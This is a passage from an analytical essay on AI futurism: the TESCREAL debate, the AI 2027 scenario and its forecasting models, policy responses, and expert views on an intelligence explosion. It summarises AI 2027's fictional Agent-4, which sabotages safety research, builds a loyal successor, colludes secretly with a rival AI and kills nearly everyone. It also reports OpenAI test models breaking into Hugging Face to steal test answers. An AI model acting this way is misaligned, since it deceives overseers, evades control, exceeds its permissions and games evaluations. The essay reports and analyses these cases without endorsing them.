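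Torres nevertheless endorsed "the transhumanist option", because banning whole fields of technology seemed "entirely implausible". This reasoning resembles Vinge's argument from competition and is not utopian. Torres later described the dream of a technological utopia as central to TESCREAL, but the 2009 essay shows that someone could support transhumanism while doubting that dream.

In the conversation with Gebru, Torres gave three reasons for leaving the movement. The first was that scholars from outside its narrow circle of white men had made its vision of the future look impoverished. The second was that the philosophical arguments for longtermism had turned out weaker than expected. The third was reading about utopian movements that became violent because their members thought a perfect future could justify almost anything. Having left the movement does not discredit Torres's later critique,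 because a former member knows the community well and people are entitled to change their minds.

### One name for people who disagree

Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh answered the critique in June 2023, almost a year before the paper appeared. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they called the critique a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They were still disputing the acronym in July 2025, when Bungacast invited them to discuss the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative might look like on *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

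The disagreements include how dangerous advanced AI is. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism and the study of existential risk, a subject on which he once edited a book with Bostrom, but he calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a time described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", also thinks the danger is very low. The table compares them with Hughes and Yudkowsky.

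| | Markets and the state | Danger from superintelligence | What to do about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Little or no regulation | Very low | Build it quickly |
| Ćirković | Opposes heavy regulation and very high taxes | Fears of extermination are mistaken | Continue |
| Hughes | Regulation, redistribution and perhaps public ownership | Real, but a sudden takeoff is unlikely | Develop it under democratic control |
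| Yudkowsky | Long distrusted regulation, now wants a worldwide ban | Extinction is extremely likely | Stop |

Torres had anticipated this objection, arguing that a bundle can contain disagreements as long as its parts have a common history, overlapping members and a similar hope for the future. Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". The links Gebru and Torres describe are mostly open friendships, public donations and published books, so "conspiracy theory" is an unfair description. But their definition is very loose. They classify people by their connections and then use the classification to explain what those people believe, although connected people may believe quite different things.

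The acronym also groups different kinds of ideas. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative and defines each part separately. Under those definitions, singularitarianism is a forecast that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon, while rationalism is mainly an attempt to think more clearly. Longtermism is a moral view, which a person can reject while accepting the forecast. Cosmism seems to be included largely because of Goertzel. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, and Gebru told Torres that she had not known what cosmism was until they worked on the paper.

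Hughes has a particular reason to object to the TESCREAL label, because it obscures the left-wing tradition he belongs to. Alexander Thomas, himself a critic of transhumanism, calls it "distinctly schismatic" in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. He notes that two of its most important forerunners, the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were socialists, and he recognises a social-democratic wing around Hughes. Thomas still thinks transhumanists persistently assume that technical progress can transcend politics. That is a fair criticism of many Extropians, but it describes Hughes poorly, since his programme consists largely of taxes, labour rights and public services.

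How much this omission matters depends on the claim. Technoprogressives had almost no influence on AI companies, so a history of those companies can reasonably cover them only briefly. But Torres also condemns transhumanism as a form of eugenics, and a judgment on the whole tradition has to take into account the people in it who wanted universal health care and a right to refuse enhancement.

### Why some build AGI and others want to ban it

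Gebru describes hopes of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres similarly argues that optimists and pessimists share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. That difference matters a great deal.

Suppose two people believe that superintelligence is possible and that a good one would lead to an enormously long and happy future. They think that future would be so long that a fifty-year delay would take away almost none of it. They should therefore build now only if the chance of success is higher now than it would be later. The first person puts it at 95% now and 90% after a delay, because a less careful rival might build it first. The second puts it at 5% now and 50% later, when researchers know more. Although they hope for the same future, the first should start a company and the second should campaign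 for a ban.

The shared vision can explain why Musk and Yudkowsky both care so much about AGI, but not which of them will build it. Gebru's image fits Musk well. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. The image also fits Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, but not since it began calling for a halt that would apply to everyone.

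A person can also want a ban without accepting any of the seven ideologies. Gebru says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who now warn about superintelligence, came from outside the bundle, and Torres recalls that the movement once struggled to interest them. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, and compares the new belief to a secular religion. A simpler explanation is that both men had spent their careers on the technology and had just watched it improve very quickly. Gebru and Torres themselves oppose building AGI, partly because nobody can show that it would be safe, and on that point they agree with Yudkowsky.

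### Present harms and future people

Gebru's main practical complaint is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI companies are hurting now. She mentions Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he lost his family because of his five months in the job. She also objects to companies that use artists' work without permission. When CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, she says he treated them as minuscule compared with his own.

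Longtermist arithmetic can make almost any present injustice look trivial. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. On that estimate, raising the chance of such a future by one part in 10^40 would add 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres fears that people who reason this way could justify terrible acts, and quotes Yudkowsky, who, when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, said there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population".

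But the fear of AI does not depend on this arithmetic. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is more than 800 million, so someone who cares only about the present generation would still have a strong reason to act. Whether 10% is a sensible estimate is a technical question. The mistreatment of data workers has no bearing on it, though a real risk of extinction would not excuse a company for that mistreatment.

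Gebru and Torres have not established that concern about future risks reduces concern about present harms. That would require evidence that regulators, journalists or donors did less about present harms because of warnings about the future. Saving money would also explain why the companies use cheap labour and free data, whatever their managers believe about posthuman civilisation.

### Becker on physical limits

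Gebru and Torres's history helps show who wanted AGI and who paid for it, but it can't settle whether superintelligence will arrive. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker attacks the promised future more directly, arguing that much of it conflicts with physics and biology. One of his main examples is Mars, where Musk hopes a settlement would preserve humanity if a disaster struck Earth. Becker points to the planet's radiation, cold and low gravity, and argues that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. In a passage quoted by Ćirković, he writes that "without supply missions from Earth, everyone on Mars would definitely die."

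Ćirković replies that every settlement depends on supplies at first, and that the sooner people begin, the sooner they can become self-sufficient. This is a reasonable defence of trying, but it assumes self-sufficiency is achievable, which is the point in dispute. Becker's argument works against Musk's plan for the near future. It has less force against longtermists who expect digital people to settle space, because digital people would not need air.

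The limit on growth applies to digital people too. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2.3% a year, it would increase roughly tenfold every century. In about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in a little over 1,300 years it would equal the entire output of the Sun. These limits rule out endless growth, but they are too distant to prevent an intelligence explosion, which needs only a large increase over a few years.

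Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by treating superintelligence as a fantasy while demanding strict regulation of the companies that pursue it. The two positions are compatible, because a company can waste electricity and accumulate political power while pursuing a machine it will never build. Someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely may also want rules in case they are wrong.

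Ćirković's reassurance about AI is weaker than his criticism of Becker. He argues that new forms of life need not replace old ones, since bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds did well alongside mammals. But many species have died out because of humans, and every other human species has disappeared. Ćirković's examples show that coexistence is possible, but Yudkowsky's argument is about whether a particular machine would have goals that allow it.

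Both writers also use funding as an argument. Becker refers to Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", and Ćirković answers that Becker himself received a grant from a foundation created by a billionaire. Funding can be a reason to check a writer's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

Becker concludes that humanity's worst problems are mostly social. "Technology can't heal the world," he writes. "We have to do that ourselves." Ćirković objects that Becker defines technology too narrowly, and cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who described it as people's active interface with the material world. Under that definition, social solutions count as technology too. But calling a tax system a technology does not make it easier to pass into law. Becker also separates technology from social action too sharply. Smallpox disappeared because scientists had a vaccine and governments organised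 its delivery, which is the combination of technical progress and public action that technoprogressives want.

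## The AI 2027 scenario and its reception

In April 2025, the month Becker's book appeared, five authors published AI 2027, a detailed story of an intelligence explosion that finishes by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI and, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

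*AI 2027* aimed at accuracy, but 2027 was its authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates on which they would have bet even money, were later because they also gave some probability to much longer waits. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, put Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. Many people took the title as a firm prediction anyway, and the authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025.

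Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why the scenario is so detailed. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about. A story with dozens of details will get some of them wrong, so it is fairer to judge AI 2027 by the mechanism it describes and the pace it predicts.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

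The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster with these systems than they would with people alone. In January 2027 a system called Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it.

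Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra programming brings diminishing returns. Later systems also choose which experiments to run. The table compares the scenario's dates with the median dates from AI 2027's own model, which assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027.

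| Milestone | What the AI can do | Scenario | Model's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of the best human engineer, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 | November 2027 |
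| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 | April 2028 |

Agent-4, the superhuman researcher, does not share its makers' goals. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and outside a few checkable subjects the training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent two months behind.

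In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and this successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. It later strikes a secret bargain with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart. In 2030 their joint successor uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone within hours because people are in its way.

In AI 2027's other ending, the vote goes 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and builds less capable systems whose reasoning people can read in English. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Humanity survives and poverty disappears, but the machines obey a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Technoprogressives would hardly call this a success, since almost nobody outside the committee has a say in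 how the machines are used. AI 2027 also stresses that this ending is not a recommendation.

### Where the dates came from

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended a trend in the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests them. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The second method estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each remaining difference between those tests and real work.

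In AI 2027, the dates after the superhuman coder depend on a research multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, a month brings ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms. But AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms supply only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed. Overall progress is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times the normal rate, which AI 2027 rounds to five. The multiplier affects only the speed of progress, so if human researchers would have run out of improvements after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out after about five weeks.

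The longest gaps between AI capability levels show how much the model relied on judgement. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI sped up research by a constant factor of 25, the step would take about nine months. But the speedup reaches 250 by the end of the step, and if it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the step takes about three and a half months. The scenario allows three months. The forecast's 80% range for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, so the same calculation gives anything from two weeks to six years. Human researchers have never crossed this gap, so past data cannot narrow the range much.

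In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answered the objection that computing power is a bottleneck in much the same way as Eth and Davidson, arguing that better algorithms get more out of the same computers. The scenario already partly accounts for this bottleneck, since 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking fifty times as fast as people, speed up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold.

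### The critique of the timelines model

The most thorough attack on the numbers came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the code for the superhuman-coder forecast, which was only about 300 lines long. titotal mainly criticized an option in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

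Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, like von Foerster's population formula. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. Fifteen doublings would take a system from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of about four working years within 32 months. If the system had started out a thousand times worse and needed ten more doublings, it would reach the same level only about five months later. With steady four-month doublings, the delay would be 40 months. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI is today.

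titotal also found that the curve had little support in the data or in theory, and that a graph the authors had published did not come from their model. They later admitted the error and replaced the graph. Lifland released a revised model in June 2025 that dealt with some of the objections, though titotal thought that most of them still applied. By July the authors had moved their median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half.

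Lifland defended the model as the least bad one available and said that publishing it had allowed critics like titotal to find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* also defended using imperfect forecasts, although its author had distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. These are fair reasons to publish a rough model, but they don't justify much confidence in its dates. A simulation with thousands of random samples can make a guess about a curve look like a measurement.

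FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the forecast, also expected superhuman coders to take longer to arrive. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, it explained why AI might get top scores on the research-engineering tests and still be far from that milestone. The tests correspond to about 500 lines of code and eight hours of skilled work in a controlled setting. A superhuman coder would have to do every coding task in AI research at thirty times the speed of a leading company's best engineer.

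### AI as a normal technology

In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which they argued instead that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it throughout. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and both from adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

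This is a strong argument about the economy, and the labour market has so far been consistent with it. It is less effective against the scenario, in which the intelligence explosion happens inside one company. OpenBrain does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt Agent-3, because only its own research department needs to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research also depends on use outside the company. Much of what makes people good at their jobs is not written down, and developers may learn it only by deploying systems and seeing where they fail. If so, slow adoption would also hold back AI meant to surpass people at everything, but it would have less effect on AI that is good only at AI research.

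The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the scenario's authors. They agreed that AI was behaving like a normal technology so far, and that a sufficiently strong artificial general intelligence would not. They still disagreed about whether anyone was likely to build such a system soon.

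### How the forecast has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in 2025 but few people used them that way, while programmers quickly adopted coding agents.

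The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.

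A single percentage for such different predictions depends on how they are combined. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75% even in February, whereas averaging by category gave the lower figure that the AI 2027 team preferred. The team deserves credit for choosing the less flattering method and for publishing every item, which makes the exercise more informative than Kurzweil's grading of himself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of other forecasters, who were also too optimistic about SWE-bench and underestimated the AI companies' revenues by about half.

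The score covers only the period before the predicted intelligence explosion. The scenario appeared 21 months before January 2027, when its takeoff begins. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that automated research will produce a takeoff, which the score doesn't test.

### Later, then earlier

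The authors' dates moved out during 2025. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old calculations and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The AI Futures Project is the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs. Its dates then moved back in three steps during 2026. Kokotajlo's own medians show the pattern, though the milestones differ:

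| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November change was the sharpest, because it brought a harder milestone forward by about a year in less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

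Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

The forecasters checked the new date with several simple methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the METR estimate, the median was February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from a single company, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them, so this agreement is less impressive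 than it looks. The forecasters also wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

A forecast that moves years later and then years earlier within twenty months is a poor basis for any plan that depends on one date. This does not mean the forecasters were careless, since they revised in both directions, published their reasons each time, and made the last change after an observation that was very unlikely under their model.

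Others moved in the same direction that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. Christiano, who had long argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, much sooner than he had before.

### The time-horizon trend and a longer wait

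METR's measurements of task length support a later date than the AI Futures Project's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The doubling time has therefore shortened again since the scenario appeared, which is some evidence that the curve accelerates, but not that it reaches infinity.

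At that rate, the horizon would be only about 58 hours in March 2027. The scenario had suggested that by then AI could complete software tasks that take people years, and with 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. To grow from 27 hours to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 6.2 times. Without further acceleration, that would take 22 months, until the autumn of 2028.

The AI Futures Project no longer relies mainly on this method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure than success on a fixed task. Whether a forecaster chooses 2027 or late 2028 therefore depends partly on which imperfect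 measurement they trust more.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, put his median for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. If AI needs as many complementary changes, faster research alone will not advance it very far.

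Even so, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2008, Hanson had put the chance of a sudden local takeoff below 1%, so the range of serious opinion has shifted since then, although the two men were estimating different things. A government that accepted Erdil's figure would have about a one in five chance of having to deal with such AI within little more than two years.

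### Readers, campaigns and bills

The scenario reached a policy audience within weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare on 15 April 2025, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025). In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) also names Vance as a reader.

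Vance is the best-documented powerful reader of AI 2027, but his response was not the one it was meant to prompt. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. The scenario can support that reaction, because OpenBrain's leaders keep going for the same reason. A reader who finds the race more convincing than the danger of disloyal machines might conclude that America should speed up.

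In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement doesn't mention AI 2027, and several of its leading supporters had been warning about superintelligence for years. Some signatories may well have read the scenario, but that would not show that it persuaded them.

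By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were issuing warnings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a July petition signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who wrote that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

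Fortune (2026) linked the alarm to an incident during OpenAI's internal testing, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. An incident like this gives people a reason to worry whether or not they know the AI 2027 scenario.

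*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI 2027 team's own proposal from the same month, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open about their work and spreading power among more companies and countries. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

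Casar's proposal targets the step on which the whole scenario depends, but it would be hard to draft. AI systems already do much of the programming at the companies that build them, so a ban on every use of AI to improve AI would stop ordinary work, a complaint Reason makes about the wider bill in its headline. A ban that applied only when AI replaced human researchers entirely might come too late, since in the scenario OpenBrain's progress is already ten times as fast while people still direct the research. Lawmakers would have to choose a threshold between the two and find a way to inspect what companies do internally.

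Vance's remark and Kokotajlo's invitation to testify show that the scenario brought its authors attention in Washington, but no comparable record shows that it changed a vote or a clause in the bill. The scenario appeared before the bill and describes what the bill targets, but the idea of self-improving machines goes back to Good, and by 2026 the AI companies were openly reporting how much of their research they had automated. The incident at Hugging Face and the July petition came only weeks before the bill. The rapid progress that made the scenario seem more credible would also have alarmed legislators without it.

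## AI researchers on the intelligence explosion in 2009 and in 2026

For decades, most people who wrote about an intelligence explosion worked outside mainstream AI research. A panel of leading AI researchers examined the idea in 2009 and thought it unlikely. In September 2026, a co-chair and another member of that panel signed a paper arguing that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion.

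### The Asilomar panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. The 25 members included the prominent machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a prize-winning driverless car. In the terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that might surpass human intelligence and to review ideas including Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

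Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering, some of which was under a moratorium at the time. The chairs wanted to write a report as clear as the biologists', but they saw no comparable urgency in AI.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It gave few reasons, but noted that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The panel also thought that futurists and science-fiction writers focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the problems of ordinary applications.

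Slow progress was good evidence against an explosion within a few years. It had less bearing on Good's argument about what happens once machines can design machines, a step the report did not examine. The report also gave no probability or timeframe, so later events can't prove the panel wrong.

The panel wanted scientists to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why they felt comfortable. But it also called for research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and for technical work on how likely the different versions were. Its short-term warnings were more specific, such as that malicious software might one day use AI to study people and organisations, then secretly act against them.

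The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report, still labelled interim, as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with two short responses, one of them by Vinge. He did not dispute the panel's scepticism. He agreed that AI research was only part of a much larger human effort, and that people needed better software and hardware for working together, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome. He contrasted the singularity with climate change because more and more people would join the work on the singularity, "mostly for happy reasons". This fits his old interest in amplifying human intelligence, but it is surprisingly mild compared with his 1993 warning that the human era would soon end.

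The other response, by the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel, was much sharper. He thought the report reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel expected neuroscience to inspire new methods, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He was right about deep learning, but its later success came more from data and computing power than from discoveries about the brain.

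### What changed in five years

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Its members had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that, five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

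Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed the machine would be given a description of its surroundings. Selman said Thrun's car was driving "blind" when it crossed a desert in 2005. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to all those existing methods.

He also mentioned large engineering teams, crowdsourced data and unprecedented commercial investment. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took the success of neural networks as support for Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. He admitted that researchers had not predicted this success and that many had abandoned neural networks.

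He still saw large gaps in what machines could do, including in common sense. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows that "it" means the table, but programs of the time could not reliably work this out. Language models later learned to handle such sentences without anyone programming in the properties of Styrofoam.

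Selman found no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments in secure laboratories, but AI researchers had no equivalent, because the same techniques served harmless and harmful purposes. He suggested building safeguards into AI systems or using separate AI systems to monitor them.

### The 2026 paper

Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had also sat on the panel, co-wrote the September 2026 paper with 20 others. These included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eth and Davidson, who had argued in 2025 that r was probably above 1. Olson (2026) reported the paper's release for Axios on 28 September in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

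Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The definition does not require infinite growth or a single machine that rewrites itself. The paper focuses on software, where the feedback loop is faster than in chip-making.

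In their account, AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. This workforce then builds AI systems that enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues estimate how large it could be from the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that models generate:

- OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
- In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person eight hours.
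- Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than present models, and that a company would use all its available computers for research. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even a far lower total would be a huge increase.

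### The estimates of r

Chan and colleagues identify four things that might prevent this process from speeding up: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. They have the most evidence about diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r, the returns to research effort, from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed above 1 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would keep accelerating.

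The 90% intervals around these estimates are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7, and from 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third lies entirely above 1.

The value of r also determines how long the acceleration would take. The table uses the simple model from the discussion of Good's argument, in which doubling research labour doubles the speed of progress. It assumes that AI systems do all the research and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace and is also what Chan and colleagues assume.

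| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 29% longer | Never | |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 1.9 years | 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.2 years | 130-fold |

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gives an r of about 1.4, but their answer was only 1.5 years. The difference arises because the averaged figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Correcting this adds only about five months, so it doesn't change their conclusion much.

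The last column of the table matters more because it shows how much software would have to improve before progress was ten times as fast. At r = 1.2, it would have to improve by a factor of a million, with r staying constant throughout. The paper acknowledges that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows where those limits are, so an estimate of r only slightly above 1 is weak evidence for an explosion.

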